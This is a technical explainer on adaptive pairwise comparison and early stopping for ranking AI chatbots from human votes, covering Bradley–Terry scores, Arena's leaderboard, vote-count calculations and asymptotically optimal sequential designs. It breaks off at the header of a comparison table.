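# Adaptive pairwise comparison with early stopping for ranking AI models from human votes

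## Ranking AI models from pairwise votes, and why close pairs cost the most

Adaptive pairwise comparison is a statistical method for ranking items by asking people to compare two at a time. Earlier votes determine which pair people see next, and voting stops once the order is clear enough. The method grew out of sequential statistics, which Abraham Wald founded in the 1940s. In 1959 Herman Chernoff added the idea of choosing each experiment based on the results so far. Evaluators now use the method to rank AI models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and Gemini. They often rely on human votes because many requests, such as drafting a letter or explaining a diagnosis, have no single correct answer. The best-known ranking of this kind comes from Arena (2026), a public website formerly called Chatbot Arena, whose text leaderboard of 22 November 2026 covers 427 models and 9,241,799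 votes.

Many votes in such a ranking add very little. A chatbot from 2023 loses to a current one so reliably that another vote on the pair changes nothing, while the two leading models can remain hard to separate after thousands of votes. A sequential design uses past votes to choose the next pair and decide when to stop, and aims to collect votes where they matter. Chen, Chen and Li (2018), in *Asymptotically Optimal Sequential Design for Rank Aggregation*, proved that such designs approach the lowest achievable total penalty for votes and ranking errors as the penalty per vote becomes very small relative to that for ranking errors. Their proof assumes that votes follow a known probability model with fixed scores. It is less settled whether these designs still save votes when voters are careless, disagree with one another or change over time.

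### What a vote records

On Arena, a user types any question and gets answers from two anonymous models. The user votes for the better answer, or presses "tie" or "both are bad", and then sees the models' names. Votes cast after the names appear do not count towards the ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), who built the site, chose comparisons over marks because they saw no way to hold some 90,000 users to one grading standard (*Chatbot Arena*). One person might give an answer 4 out of 5 where another would give it 3, and choosing between two answers avoids this problem.

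Controlled tests mostly favour comparisons over ratings, though the margin depends on the task. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 experts judge 150 Chinese paintings, both by comparing pairs and by rating each painting from 1 to 5. Agreement among the experts, measured by Kendall's W (0 for no agreement, 1 for identical rankings), was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. The gap persisted when the researchers equalised the number of judgements, which they did because the experts had made 45,900 comparisons and only 3,750 ratings.

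The advantage was much smaller for translations. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025) compared choosing the better of two translations shown side by side with the usual practice of marking errors in one translation at a time. The side-by-side choice raised agreement between raters (Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect) only from 0.218 to 0.238 for Chinese to English and from 0.235 to 0.240 for English to German, but it cost about a third less.

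There is little evidence on whether pairwise comparisons are faster than direct ratings. The five raters in *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* (2026) took 13.9 seconds for a comparison and 25.3 seconds for a direct rating. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) found no significant time saving, because reading the captions took up much of the time with either method. Chatbot answers are probably closer to the captions than to the art, because a voter has to read two answers, which averaged 269 tokens (roughly 200 words) each in Arena's early data.

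A vote for the better of two answers also does not show whether either was good, so Zhao and colleagues needed ratings to anchor their ranking to an absolute scale.

### From votes to scores

Most leaderboards of this kind turn votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each AI model a number θ, its score, and assumes that the chance of one model beating another depends only on the gap between their scores:

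P(model 1 beats model 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ₁ − θ₂)))

Two models with equal scores each have a 0.5 chance of winning, and a gap of 0.405 gives the higher-scored model a 0.6 chance. Only gaps matter, so the zero point is arbitrary. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, the two gaps add up, and under the formula A must beat C about 69% of the time. Votes on two pairs therefore provide information about a third, provided that people's votes follow the formula.

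Leaderboards usually rescale the scores to Elo points, the units used for chess ratings. One unit of θ equals about 174 Elo points, and a 400-point lead means 10 to 1 odds of winning a vote. The conversion is easy to get wrong. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) gives a 0.53 chance that Arena's first-placed model beats the one in 50th place, which is 50 points lower, but the Elo formula gives 0.57.

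Arena estimates the scores by maximum likelihood, which means it picks the set of scores that makes the recorded votes most probable. If A wins 60 of 100 votes against B, the maximum-likelihood gap is ln(60/40) = 0.405, or 70 points. Earlier versions of the site used Elo's own method, but Chiang and colleagues switched to Bradley–Terry scores because they are better statistical estimates.

Chen and colleagues take a Bayesian approach to this. A prior is a probability distribution over the scores before any vote, and the posterior is that distribution updated with the votes. If we start by treating every win rate for A as equally likely, and A then wins 60 of 100 votes, the probability that A is the better model is about 98%.

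Kendall distance measures the error of a finished ranking by counting the pairs that the ranking puts in the wrong order. If the true order is A, B, C, D, then B, A, C, D has a distance of 1 and D, A, B, C has a distance of 3.

### How many votes one pair needs

Suppose A truly wins 60% of its votes against B. To rank A above B with confidence, an evaluator has to rule out both a tie and a lead for B. The tie is harder to rule out, because its 50% win rate is closer to 60% than any rate that would put B ahead.

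Each vote for A is 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 times as probable under the true win rate as under a tie. Each vote for B is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 times as probable. Taking logarithms lets the evidence add up from vote to vote: a vote for A contributes +0.182 and a vote for B contributes −0.223. Since A collects six votes in ten, the average contribution is 0.6 × 0.182 − 0.4 × 0.223, or about 0.020. This average is the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler), the mean evidence that one vote gives for the true scores over a rival set of scores. For a true win rate p against a tie it equals

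D = p ln(2p) + (1 − p) ln(2(1 − p))

The expected number of votes equals the expected evidence at stopping divided by the mean evidence per vote. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Sequential probability ratio test* obtains this ratio from Wald's lemma, and Chen and colleagues arrive at the same ratio for whole rankings. Their required evidence is |ln c|, where c is the penalty for one vote relative to the penalty for one wrongly ordered pair. If c is one thousandth, the required evidence is ln(1000) ≈ 6.9, so the votes must be a thousand times as probable under A's true lead as under a tie.

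The table gives figures for four win rates, calculated from the formula rather than measured in tests. They are approximate averages and count only votes between the two models being compared.

| True win rate | Gap in Elo points | Evidence per vote (KL divergence) | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 147 | 0.0823 | about 84 |
| 0.60 | 70 | 0.0201 | about 343 |
| 0.55 | 35 | 0.00501 | about 1,380 |
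| 0.51 | 7 | 0.00020 | about 34,500 |

The bottom row shows an ordinary case. For example, on Arena's November leaderboard, Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first with 1,527 points, 7 more than Gemini 4 Argon.

Halving the gap roughly quadruples the votes needed. For small gaps, D is close to one-eighth of the square of the score gap, so a pair needs about 1.67 million votes divided by the square of its gap in Elo points. At 3.5 points, that is about 136,000 votes. The gap is squared because a smaller gap both makes each vote weaker evidence and brings the votes for A and for B closer to cancelling out. Requiring odds of 10,000 to 1 instead of 1,000 to 1 matters far less, adding only a third to the votes in every row.

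Arena's margins of error follow the same pattern. In an undated snapshot of its text leaderboard, the first model has 1,526 ± 10 points from 4,273 votes and the second has 1,522 ± 5 from 20,779. The second model has nearly five times as many votes and half the margin of error.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, votes comparing two close models with third parties also help rank the pair, but the number of votes needed still grows with the inverse square of the gap. Ren, Liu and Shroff (2019), in *On Sample Complexity Upper and Lower Bounds for Exact Ranking from Noisy Comparisons*, studied methods that may compare any items in any order and must find the exact ranking with a set confidence. Every such method needs a number of votes that grows at least as fast as the sum, over all items, of one divided by the squared gap to the nearest neighbour, where the gap is the distance of the win rate from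 one half. This bound holds even for methods that know the votes follow the Bradley–Terry model, and under mild conditions the paper's algorithm matches it up to a constant factor.

### Moving votes and stopping early

If close pairs need hundreds of times more votes than distant ones, choosing every pair equally often (uniform sampling) wastes votes. Arena's 427 models form 90,951 pairs. Splitting its 9.2 million votes evenly would give each pair about 102, enough for only the top row of the table.

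An evaluator can reduce the total number of votes needed by moving votes from settled pairs to unsettled ones. Suppose model A leads B by 35 points and B leads C by 147. The pair A–B needs about 1,380 votes and B–C about 84. A's lead over C then follows from those two results, so the total is about 1,460. Uniform sampling has to keep collecting votes on all three pairs until A–B is clear, which takes about 4,140 votes if only direct votes count, or about 3,000 if the Bradley–Terry fit also uses the votes involving C. Even compared with the lower figure, the adaptive plan needs only about half as many votes. The saving can grow with more models and a wider spread of gaps, but it is small when all the gaps are alike. Arena already samples new and leading models more often than others.

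The other way to save votes is to stop as soon as everything important is settled. An evaluator who fixes the number of votes in advance has to guess the rating gap, and guessing 35 points when the true gap is 147 wastes about 1,300 votes on one pair. Deciding when to stop based on the votes so far avoids this guess. Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that, for choosing between two fully specified hypotheses, the sequential probability ratio test needs the fewest observations on average of any test with error rates as low. This test stops when the likelihood ratio crosses a preset bound. Arena has a looser published policy of listing a model once its rating "stabilizes", after at least 1,000 votes (*Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, 2026).

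### Full order, top group, or new against old

What counts as unsettled depends on what the ranking is for, and the cost differs enormously between one purpose and another.

Ranking every model in order takes the most votes. In Arena's undated snapshot, the first 50 models lie within 55 points, so neighbours are about 1.1 points apart on average. At that distance, one pair needs around 1.3 million votes, and the 49 neighbouring pairs together need about 65 million, seven times as many as the whole November leaderboard holds. That total assumes even spacing, which needs the fewest votes, and it rises if models bunch together. Arena shows the uncertainty in this order by printing a rank spread beside each position, which it defines as the best and worst rank that the confidence intervals allow. In the snapshot, the first two models both have a spread of 1 to 3.

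Finding the top k models takes fewer votes than ranking them all, because the order within the top k and the order among the rest don't matter. Heckel, Simchowitz and colleagues (2018), in *Approximate Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons*, rank items by their chance of beating a randomly chosen rival, which gives the same order as Bradley–Terry scores. The number of votes needed again depends on one over the square of a distance, here each item's distance from the boundary between places k and k + 1.

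The choice of k therefore greatly affects the number of votes needed. Second and third place on the November leaderboard are 8 points apart, and confirming that gap takes about 26,000 direct votes. Tenth and eleventh are only 3 points apart, and confirming that gap takes about 185,000. Accepting a few mistakes also reduces the number of votes. Heckel and colleagues show that, for evenly spaced items, allowing h wrong members in the top group divides the number by roughly h. With 1,000 items, allowing ten errors in the top hundred reduces it from the order of a million votes to the order of 100,000.

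A developer who only wants to know whether a new version beats the old one has just one pair to compare. According to the table, this takes about 1,380 votes if the new version wins 55% of the time. Developers of chess programs routinely make the same kind of comparison, using games instead of votes. Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics* describes how that program's testers use a generalised sequential probability ratio test, which replaces the unknown quantities with maximum-likelihood estimates, to find out as quickly as possible whether a code change made a difference. The testers play no games to rank other programs, because those rankings don't affect the decision.

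## The cost function and the fewest votes any design can need

How many votes to collect depends on how much harm a wrong ranking would do. Chen and colleagues combine votes and ranking errors into a single penalty, then ask how low any method of choosing pairs and deciding when to stop can make it.

The evaluator in their setting has K models with unknown scores and treats the scores as draws from a prior. A policy consists of a rule that gives each pair its chance of coming next, a stopping time T (which is also the number of votes) and a final ranking. The rule and the stopping time may depend on earlier votes but not on later ones. The Bayes risk of a policy is

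risk = E[Kendall distance] + c · E[T]

where E is an average over the scores that the prior allows, the votes, and any randomness in the choice of pairs. A value of c = 0.001 means that one misordered pair is as bad as 1,000 extra votes.

Suppose an evaluator has four models, which form six pairs, and is comparing two policies with publishing a random order. The vote counts and error rates are invented for illustration.

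| Policy | Average votes | Average misordered pairs | Risk at c = 0.0001 | Risk at c = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0 | 3 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Shorter vote | 3,000 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 3.4 |
| Longer vote | 5,000 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 5.1 |

At c = 0.0001 the longer vote is slightly better than the shorter one. At c = 0.001 a random order is better than both, because 3,000 votes alone add as much to the cost function as the three pairs that a random order gets wrong on average.

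### Setting c from rater pay

An evaluator who pays raters can find c by dividing the price of a vote by the price of a mistake. If a rater earns $20 an hour and judges 40 pairs an hour, a vote costs 50 cents. If the evaluator would pay $500 to avoid one misordered pair, c is 0.001.

*Ranking Experiments under Sequential Sampling* (Li and Liu, 2026) shows that the cost per observation, c, affects the best policy only relative to the stakes, so multiplying all the stakes by some factor has the same effect as dividing c by that factor. Chernoff (1973) made the same point about his own formulas in *Approaches in Sequential Design of Experiments*. They contain log c, which makes no sense if c is in dollars, so c has to be divided by the cost of a wrong decision. Arena doesn't pay its voters, so its c would have to reflect something else, such as the computing cost of two answers or the delay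 before a new model gets its rank.

The $500 is harder to justify than the 50 cents. Kendall distance counts every misordered pair equally, so swapping two nearly equal models costs as much as ranking a 2023 chatbot above a current one. A company relying on the ranking would lose little from the first mistake but a lot from the second. The exact value of c matters little for a pair that is clearly worth settling, but for a very close pair it determines whether to collect the votes at all.

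### From Wald's test to Chernoff's choice of experiments

The simplest version of the problem has one experiment and two fully specified hypotheses. Wald (1945) introduced the sequential probability ratio test for it in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*. If each observation costs c and a wrong decision costs 1, it is best to stop when the probability of error has fallen to about c. After that, even an observation that removed all doubt would save less than it cost. The required evidence, and therefore the number of observations, grows with |log c|. The expected cost of errors is then only about c, while the observations cost about c·|log c|, so sampling accounts for nearly all of the risk when c is small.

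KL divergence has this role only because the evaluator can choose when to stop. Li and Liu illustrate this with two sources of labels for a yes-or-no question. Labels from a crowd are right 75% of the time. Labels from an expert pool are blank 90% of the time, and the rest are right 99.9% of the time. With exactly 20 labels, the error rate is 0.9% for the crowd and 6.1% for the experts, because all 20 expert labels may be blank. If the evaluator can choose when to stop and uses 20 labels on average, the error rate is 0.0017% for the crowd and 0.0005% for the experts. The mean evidence per label, calculated from these accuracies, is 0.55 for the crowd and 0.69 for the experts.

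In Chernoff's 1959 theory, the experimenter chooses among several experiments, and the best choice depends on the unknown truth. Chernoff's solution has the experimenter treat the current maximum-likelihood estimate as true, find the rival explanation that would be hardest to rule out, and pick the experiment, or random mixture of experiments, that gives the most evidence against that rival. Chernoff proved this rule asymptotically optimal for finitely many possible states of the world, and Albert (1961), in *The Sequential Design of Experiments for Infinitely Many States of Nature*, extended the result to infinitely many.

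Ranking by votes fits this scheme, with each pair of models as one available experiment. Chen and colleagues needed new proofs because each possible order covers a continuous range of scores, and because Kendall distance measures how wrong a ranking is, while earlier theories mostly counted a decision as right or wrong. With only two models, there is only one pair to compare, so the problem reduces to a sequential test of which model is better.

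### The hardest rival ranking

For true scores θ, the highest rate at which votes can provide evidence for the correct order is

D(θ) = max over λ of min over θ̃ of Σ λᵢⱼ · KLᵢⱼ(θ‖θ̃)

Here θ̃ is a rival set of scores that the prior allows and that puts the models in a different order. KLᵢⱼ is the average evidence against θ̃ from one vote on models i and j, and λᵢⱼ is that pair's share of the votes, so the sum is the average evidence per vote. The minimum over θ̃ is the evidence against the rival that is hardest to rule out under a given allocation of votes. Maximizing over allocations then gives the largest value this minimum can have.

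Twenty models have about 2.4 quintillion possible orders, but finding the hardest rival to the true order requires checking only 19 cases, because any other order must reverse at least one pair of neighbours in the true order. Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Optimal Top-k Identification from Pairwise Comparisons*, use a similar reduction for finding the top k of n models, where a rival must reverse some pair with one model inside the top group and one outside. Their bound has the same max–min form, but they fix the permitted probability of error instead of a cost per vote.

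Suppose, for example, that A leads B by 35 Elo points and B leads C by 35. If all votes went to A–B, each would give 0.0050 units of evidence against a tie between A and B but none against a tie between B and C. Splitting the votes equally between A–B and B–C gives an average of 0.0025 units per vote against each tie. The best allocation raises this to about 0.0027 by giving 42% of the votes to each neighbouring pair and 15% to A–C. The votes on A–C help because a tie between A and B would also shrink A's lead over C, unless B's lead over C grew to compensate. At c = 0.001, this allocation needs about 2,570 votes and uniform sampling about 2,760. The difference is small because the gaps between neighbours are equal.

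An allocation must also link all the models through some chain of comparisons. Goldberger and Rudi point out that if no model in one group is ever compared with a model in another, a rival set of scores can be higher for everything in one group without changing the win rate of any pair that voters see. No number of votes could then rule out those scores, unless a limit on the scores prevented the shift.

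### Why no design can do better

Chen and colleagues prove that, as c approaches zero, the lowest risk any policy can achieve is at least

c · E[ |log c| / D(Θ) ]

up to a factor that tends to 1. The capital Θ marks the scores as random draws from the prior. The fraction is the required evidence divided by the best evidence rate, and the c in front turns votes into a penalty.

The proof first sets aside any policy whose expected Kendall distance is at least c·|log c|², because its errors alone exceed the bound once c is small enough. Any other policy has a smaller expected distance. To be that accurate, it must usually stop with posterior odds of nearly 1/c for the true order against any order that reverses one of its pairs, which takes evidence of nearly |log c|.

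A policy can't expect to gather that much evidence with far fewer votes than the bound. Even if the allocation changes after every vote, the average evidence against the hardest rival is at most D(θ) per vote. After 90% of |log c|/D(θ) votes, a policy can therefore expect at most 90% of the evidence it needs, and it can stop only if the votes happen to have provided more than expected. Chen and colleagues limit the probability of this with the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, which bounds how likely a sum of limited random steps is to stray far from its expected path. As |log c| grows, the probability of stopping that early tends to zero.

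### Designs that reach the bound

Chen and colleagues also construct two policies that attain this bound. Both usually follow the allocation that would be best if the current score estimates were correct, but occasionally pick a pair at random. They differ only in their stopping rules.

Both policies have an expected Kendall distance of O(c), meaning at most a fixed multiple of c. Their expected number of votes is at most E[|log c|/D(Θ)], up to a factor that tends to 1. The votes add about c·|log c| to the risk and the errors only about c, so the errors become negligible as c shrinks. Matching the bound on votes is therefore enough to match the bound on total risk.

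The accuracy result holds for any pair-selection rule that samples every pair often enough, including uniform sampling, because voting stops only once the evidence is sufficient. Choosing pairs well reduces the number of votes needed to reach that point.

Asymptotic optimality does not guarantee low risk at any particular c. A policy that wasted 10,000 votes at the start and then followed the optimal design would still be asymptotically optimal, because 10,000 becomes negligible as the total vote count grows without limit. But an evaluator using that policy with a budget of 20,000 votes would waste half of them.

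At a realistic c, the lower bound can even be far above the true minimum. Take two models and a prior under which the better one wins very close to 51% of the votes. A tie is then impossible, so the votes only have to rule out a 51% win rate for the other model. At c = 0.001, the formula gives about 8,600 votes, a quarter of the number needed to rule out a tie, and a penalty of 8.6. Ordering the models by coin toss, with no votes, has a risk of only 0.5. The theorem still holds because it concerns only the limit. For this prior, the formula falls below the risk of a coin toss once a misordered pair is penalized as much as about 25,000 votes.

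### What the theorem assumes

**The prior must exclude ties and near-ties**, for example by requiring a minimum gap between every two models. Statisticians call the excluded range an indifference zone. Without it, the formula fails because the number of votes needed grows with one over the squared gap, so its average is infinite under a prior that allows gaps arbitrarily close to zero. Chernoff describes the same failure in his own theory, which couldn't handle even the question of whether one drug works more often than another. Schwarz in 1962, and Kiefer and Sacks in 1963, restored the optimality results by adding indifference zones.

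This assumption fits a crowded leaderboard badly. Arena's undated snapshot has 50 models within 55 Elo points, so any minimum gap above about 1.1 points would be inconsistent with the displayed scores. An evaluator who doesn't know the minimum gap can leave it out of the calculations, and Chen and colleagues say the risk then stays within a constant factor of the minimum risk. For two models exactly at the minimum gap, that factor is about four if the gap is small, because the policy has to rule out a tie, which a prior with a minimum gap already excludes.

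The prior must confine the scores to a limited range and give every order of the models some probability. The limited range bounds the evidence from any single vote, as the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality requires. It rules out a bell-curve prior but is otherwise easy to accept. For example, a limit of 1,000 Elo points on any gap still allows a model to win 316 votes out of 317. Because every order must have some probability, the evaluator also can't assume in advance that a 2023 chatbot is certain to rank below a current one.

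Votes must exactly follow the assumed probability model, which can be Bradley–Terry or another smooth model in which different scores always imply different win rates for at least one pair. Each vote must also name a winner, so Arena's "tie" and "both are bad" votes need separate treatment. A wrong model makes the stopping rule unreliable as well as the scores, because the policy uses the model to calculate how much evidence the votes provide.

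**Judges must be identical and independent.** The probability that A beats B must be the same whoever votes, and one vote must not influence another. A person who votes 50 times with the same unusual taste breaks both conditions. Chen and colleagues leave differing judges to future work, and suggest adding a random effect for each judge to the vote model and allowing some judges to cost more than others. *Model-free Rank Aggregation in the Presence of Rater Heterogeneity* (2025) is a later attempt to rank items when raters differ.

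Every pair must keep a minimum chance of selection, even if its result looks settled. Otherwise a few unlucky early votes could produce a wrong estimate, and the design might then not select the pairs whose votes would correct it. The random choices used for this exploration must also become rare as c shrinks, or they would waste a fixed share of the votes.

### How remote the limit is

Chen and colleagues' exploration assumption, labeled A6, requires every pair's probability of being chosen at each step to be at least |log c|^(−1/2+δ) for some positive constant δ. Twenty models form 190 pairs, so the least likely pair can have a probability of at most 1/190. Even with δ close to zero, |log c| must then be at least 190², or 36,100, which means c must be about 10^(−15,678) or smaller.

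Even at this value, the design could not be adaptive, because all 190 pairs would need exactly equal probabilities. For random exploration to take only 10% of the votes, |log c| must exceed 3.6 million. At c = 0.001, where |log c| is 6.9, the condition can hold only when there are two models. The smallest c in the paper's simulations is 2^(−75), where |log c| is 52.

These figures show when the theorem applies, not how well the method performs. Constants don't matter in the limit, so the proof would work equally well if A6 required only a thousandth of the stated probability, which would make the required |log c| far smaller. Chen and colleagues also note that evaluators can use their policies whether or not the technical conditions on the prior hold. But the theorem can't provide a guarantee for 20 models at any value of c that an evaluator would realistically choose.

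Goldberger and Rudi list four sources of loss before the limit: learning the allocation, estimating the scores, forced exploration, and early mistakes about which models belong in the top group. With the exploration rate they recommend, their bounds on the losses from estimation and exploration shrink roughly in inverse proportion to the cube root of the number of votes, so cutting either bound to a tenth takes about a thousand times as many votes. For 20 models, the bound on the exploration loss is too loose to guarantee any evidence until about 23 million votes. The actual loss may be much smaller.

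Simulations give some evidence of how much this matters at ordinary sample sizes. Chernoff called his approach "very coarse" for moderate samples, because it gives an estimate from a few observations as much weight as one from many. He cited experiments by Meeter, Pirie and Blot. Their paper *A Comparison of Two Model-Discrimination Criteria* (1968) compared his rule with one by Box and Hill, which picks experiments using an approximation of how much they should reduce uncertainty. One task was to find the odd coin in a group, and another was to put three populations with known averages in the right order. The Box–Hill rule isn't asymptotically optimal in general, yet it did better on both tasks when the error rate was around 5%. Chernoff attributed this to his rule's early choices, which could concentrate on uninformative experiments. Meeter and colleagues found that minor changes to his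 procedures improved the results.

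## How the next pair is chosen

Chen and colleagues choose each pair in four steps:

1. Fit the scores to all the votes so far by maximum likelihood.
2. Treat these scores as true and find the allocation that solves the max–min problem for D(θ).
3. With a small probability p, pick a pair at random, with the same chance for every pair. Otherwise, draw a pair using the allocation's shares as probabilities.
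4. Show the pair to a voter, add the vote to the data, and return to step 1 unless the stopping rule ends the voting.

The first pair is random because there are no votes to fit yet.

### Solving the max–min problem

Chen and colleagues solve step 2 with mirror descent, an iterative method suited to quantities that must stay positive and add up to 1. The shares can start out equal. Each round first finds the hardest rival under the current shares. For the Bradley–Terry model without a required minimum gap, this means solving one smooth convex problem for each pair of neighbours in the ranking, which standard solvers can usually do for a moderately large number of models. The round then multiplies each pair's share by exp(η · KLᵢⱼ), where KLᵢⱼ is the evidence one vote on the pair gives against that rival, and rescales the shares to add up to 1. The step size η shrinks in proportion to one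 over the square root of the number of rounds.

Suppose A leads B by 0.1 (17 Elo points) and B leads C by 0.5 (87 points). Under equal shares, the rival hardest to rule out is one in which A and B tie. A vote on A–B gives about 0.00125 units of evidence against it, and a vote on either of the other pairs gives about 0.0003, so the share of A–B grows. Eventually so few votes involve C that a tie between B and C becomes harder to rule out than a tie between A and B. Against that rival, votes on B–C and A–C give about 0.03 units each and votes on A–B give almost nothing, so the shares swing back. The final shares are the average over all rounds, which evens out the swings. The gap between their evidence rate and the best possible rate shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of rounds, so halving the guaranteed limit on that gap takes four times as many rounds.

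### What goes wrong without random draws

The random draws guard against an unlucky start. Suppose C is only 0.1 below B, so it should win 47.5% of their votes, but it loses nine of the first ten. This happens about 1.4% of the time, and with many models it will probably happen to one of them. The fitted gap is then ln 9, or about 2.2. At that gap, a vote on B–C appears to give nearly 300 times as much evidence as a vote on A–B, so the allocation includes C in only about one vote in 300. If 10% of the pairs are random, the random draws alone include C in one vote in 15.

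Chen and colleagues bound the probability that the fitted scores are still far from the true ones after n votes. The bound shrinks exponentially in n times the square of the smallest selection probability of any pair. Halving that probability therefore roughly quadruples the number of votes needed for the same guarantee, and there is no guarantee if some pair has zero probability of being selected.

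Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026) give another reason to keep every pair in the selection. In *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, they studied Arena-style voting in which the platform adapts its choice of pairs. They proved that if a pair's selection probability shrinks to zero, no estimate of its win rate can be both stable under small changes in voters' behaviour and accurate at the usual rate, with an error proportional to one over the square root of the total number of votes, though slower rates remain possible.

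This result treats each pair's win rate as a separate unknown. If the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly, votes on other pairs can make up for missing votes on a given pair, and random draws can safely become rarer as votes accumulate. An evaluator who doubts that Bradley–Terry holds has more reason to keep a fixed minimum probability of choosing each pair.

Random draws sometimes show users two weak models or run an expensive one for little benefit. Sargent and colleagues reduce the minimum probability by adding an AI judge's predictions and using human votes to correct the judge's bias. The better the judge predicts human votes, the less random sampling their method needs, but the minimum can't fall to zero as long as human votes are noisy.

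### Why the closest pair doesn't get every vote

Chen and colleagues' method spreads votes across pairs, partly because the order of every pair of neighbours has to be settled and partly because one vote can help to settle several pairs. Their introduction describes the intuition as comparing "the most indistinguishable pair of items". Taken literally, that would be a bad rule, because with gaps of 0.1 and 0.5, every vote would go to A–B and C's place would never be determined.

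An analogy with electrical circuits makes this easy to calculate. When gaps are small, the evidence that a vote gives against a rival is close to one-eighth of the square of the change that the rival makes to that pair's gap. Now picture each model as a junction and each pair as a wire whose conductance is the pair's share of the votes. The evidence per vote against swapping A and B is then

gap² × effective conductance / 8

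where the gap is A's lead over B, and the effective conductance measures how easily current flows between A and B through the whole circuit. For three models it is

λ_AB + (λ_AC × λ_BC) / (λ_AC + λ_BC)

The first term corresponds to the direct wire between A and B, and the second to the route through C. The analogy works because the alternative that is hardest to rule out ties A and B while changing the other gaps as little as the votes allow. This is the same minimization problem as in a circuit, where voltages settle at the values that lose the least power.

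Research on estimation errors supports this. Hendrickx, Olshevsky and Saligrama (2019), in *Graph Resistance and Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*, proved that for a fixed set of pairs with equally many votes on each, the relative error of the best possible estimates scales with the square root of the comparison graph's resistance, up to logarithmic factors, once there are enough votes. *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (2026) bounds the error for a single pair by a term that depends on the effective resistance between its two items (one divided by the effective conductance), plus a term for how well connected the graph is overall.

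The table applies the formula to the three-model example, using 6.9 as the required evidence, which is the value for c = 0.001. The figures are calculations that assume the score estimates are accurate.

| Shares of A–B / B–C / A–C | Evidence per vote against swapping A and B | Evidence per vote against swapping B and C | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% / 0 / 0 | 0.00125 | 0 | no number is enough |
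| 96% / 4% / 0 | 0.00120 | 0.00120 | about 5,750 |
| 96% / 2% / 2% | 0.00121 | 0.00124 | about 5,700 |
| a third each | 0.00063 | 0.01563 | about 11,050 |

The allocation in the third row is nearly optimal. Uniform sampling needs nearly twice as many votes because it collects 25 times as much evidence on B–C as on A–B. Assigning some votes to A–C saves only about 50 here, so most of the benefit comes from concentrating votes on A–B.

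In this case, drawing 10% of the pairs at random raises the total by only 5%, from about 5,700 to about 6,000. The increase is small because a third of the random draws land on A–B anyway, and the rest still provide some evidence about it.

### Savings come from unequal gaps

If B's lead over C shrinks from 0.5 to 0.1, the best allocation is the 42/42/15 split from the earlier example with equal gaps. It needs about 10,300 votes, only 7% fewer than uniform sampling. Uniform sampling needs 11,050 votes whether B leads C by 0.1 or 0.5, because the A–B gap determines its total. With the best allocation, the total falls by nearly half when B's lead over C widens from 0.1 to 0.5.

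The possible saving grows with the number of models. Under uniform sampling of K models, the effective conductance between any two is 1/(K − 1). If only one pair is close and the rest are easy to settle, the best allocation can give that pair nearly all the votes and raise its conductance to almost 1. Uniform sampling can therefore need up to about K − 1 times as many votes. With 20 models, that is 19 times as many, and it would be 190 times as many if only direct votes between the two models counted.

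The easy pairs also need some votes, which reduces the factor in practice. Suppose 20 models have one gap of 0.1 between neighbours and 18 gaps of 0.5. Comparing neighbours directly settles the whole order in about 9,600 votes, with about 5,500 going to the close pair. Uniform sampling needs at least 105,000 votes, about 11 times as many.

Uniform sampling does even worse than the K − 1 rule suggests when the other models are far away in rating. A vote between models 400 Elo points apart has a third of the conductance of a vote between equals, because its outcome is more predictable. A leaderboard that includes both old and current chatbots has many such pairs.

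### Other ways to choose a pair

Several simpler rules choose the next pair without solving the max–min problem. They differ in what they calculate for each pair, and some are designed for a goal other than ranking the models correctly.

**Smallest Wald statistic.** This rule picks the pair whose Wald statistic, the estimated gap divided by its standard error, is smallest in absolute value. Chen and colleagues compared their own design with it. When gaps are small, half the square of the statistic is approximately the evidence against a swap, so the rule finds the same weak point as the max–min problem. But it always puts the next vote on that pair, even if a vote on another pair would help more. With equal gaps among three models, it eventually splits the votes evenly between A–B and B–C, which takes as many votes as uniform sampling.

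The standard error offers some protection against early bad luck. In the example where C loses nine of its first ten votes against B, the Wald statistic for B–C is only about 2.1. Stopping requires evidence of 6.9, which corresponds to a statistic of about 3.7, so the rule must choose B–C again before voting can end.

**Expected information gain** is a Bayesian rule that picks the pair whose next vote is expected to change the posterior distribution of the scores the most. For each of the two possible outcomes, it calculates how far the posterior would move, usually measured by KL divergence, and then averages the two results, weighted by their predicted probabilities. Information about any of the scores counts, even if it doesn't affect the order.

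Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, explain why that difference matters. They study which pairs of chatbot answers people should label to train a reward model, a system that predicts human preferences. Many existing methods for this task use designs that make the estimates as precise as possible overall (D-optimal) or for the least certain pair (G-optimal). These criteria depend only on the width of the confidence intervals. But a pair's order is clear only when the interval for its gap excludes zero, which depends on the size of the gap as well as the interval's width. Zhao and Jun therefore minimize the largest ratio of uncertainty to gap. Applied to ranking, this gives the same allocation as maximizing the smallest value of gap² × effective conductance.

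Choosing pairs by information gain is much like using a D-optimal design. With a normal approximation to the posterior, the gain from one vote is ½ ln(1 + w(1 − w)v), where w is the estimated win rate and v is the variance of the estimated gap. The size of the gap affects the gain only through w(1 − w), which is 0.249 for a gap of 0.1 and 0.235 for a gap of 0.5. In the three-model example, the rule would therefore settle on shares of about 35%, 33% and 32%, close to uniform sampling. It saves more votes when some pairs are lopsided, since w(1 − w) falls to 0.083 at a gap of 400 Elo points. The rule that Chiang and colleagues published for Arena also targets interval width.

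The next table compares the long-run number of votes for three models, again calculated from the formula with accurate estimates.

| Rule | Gaps of 0.1 and 0.5 | Both gaps 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
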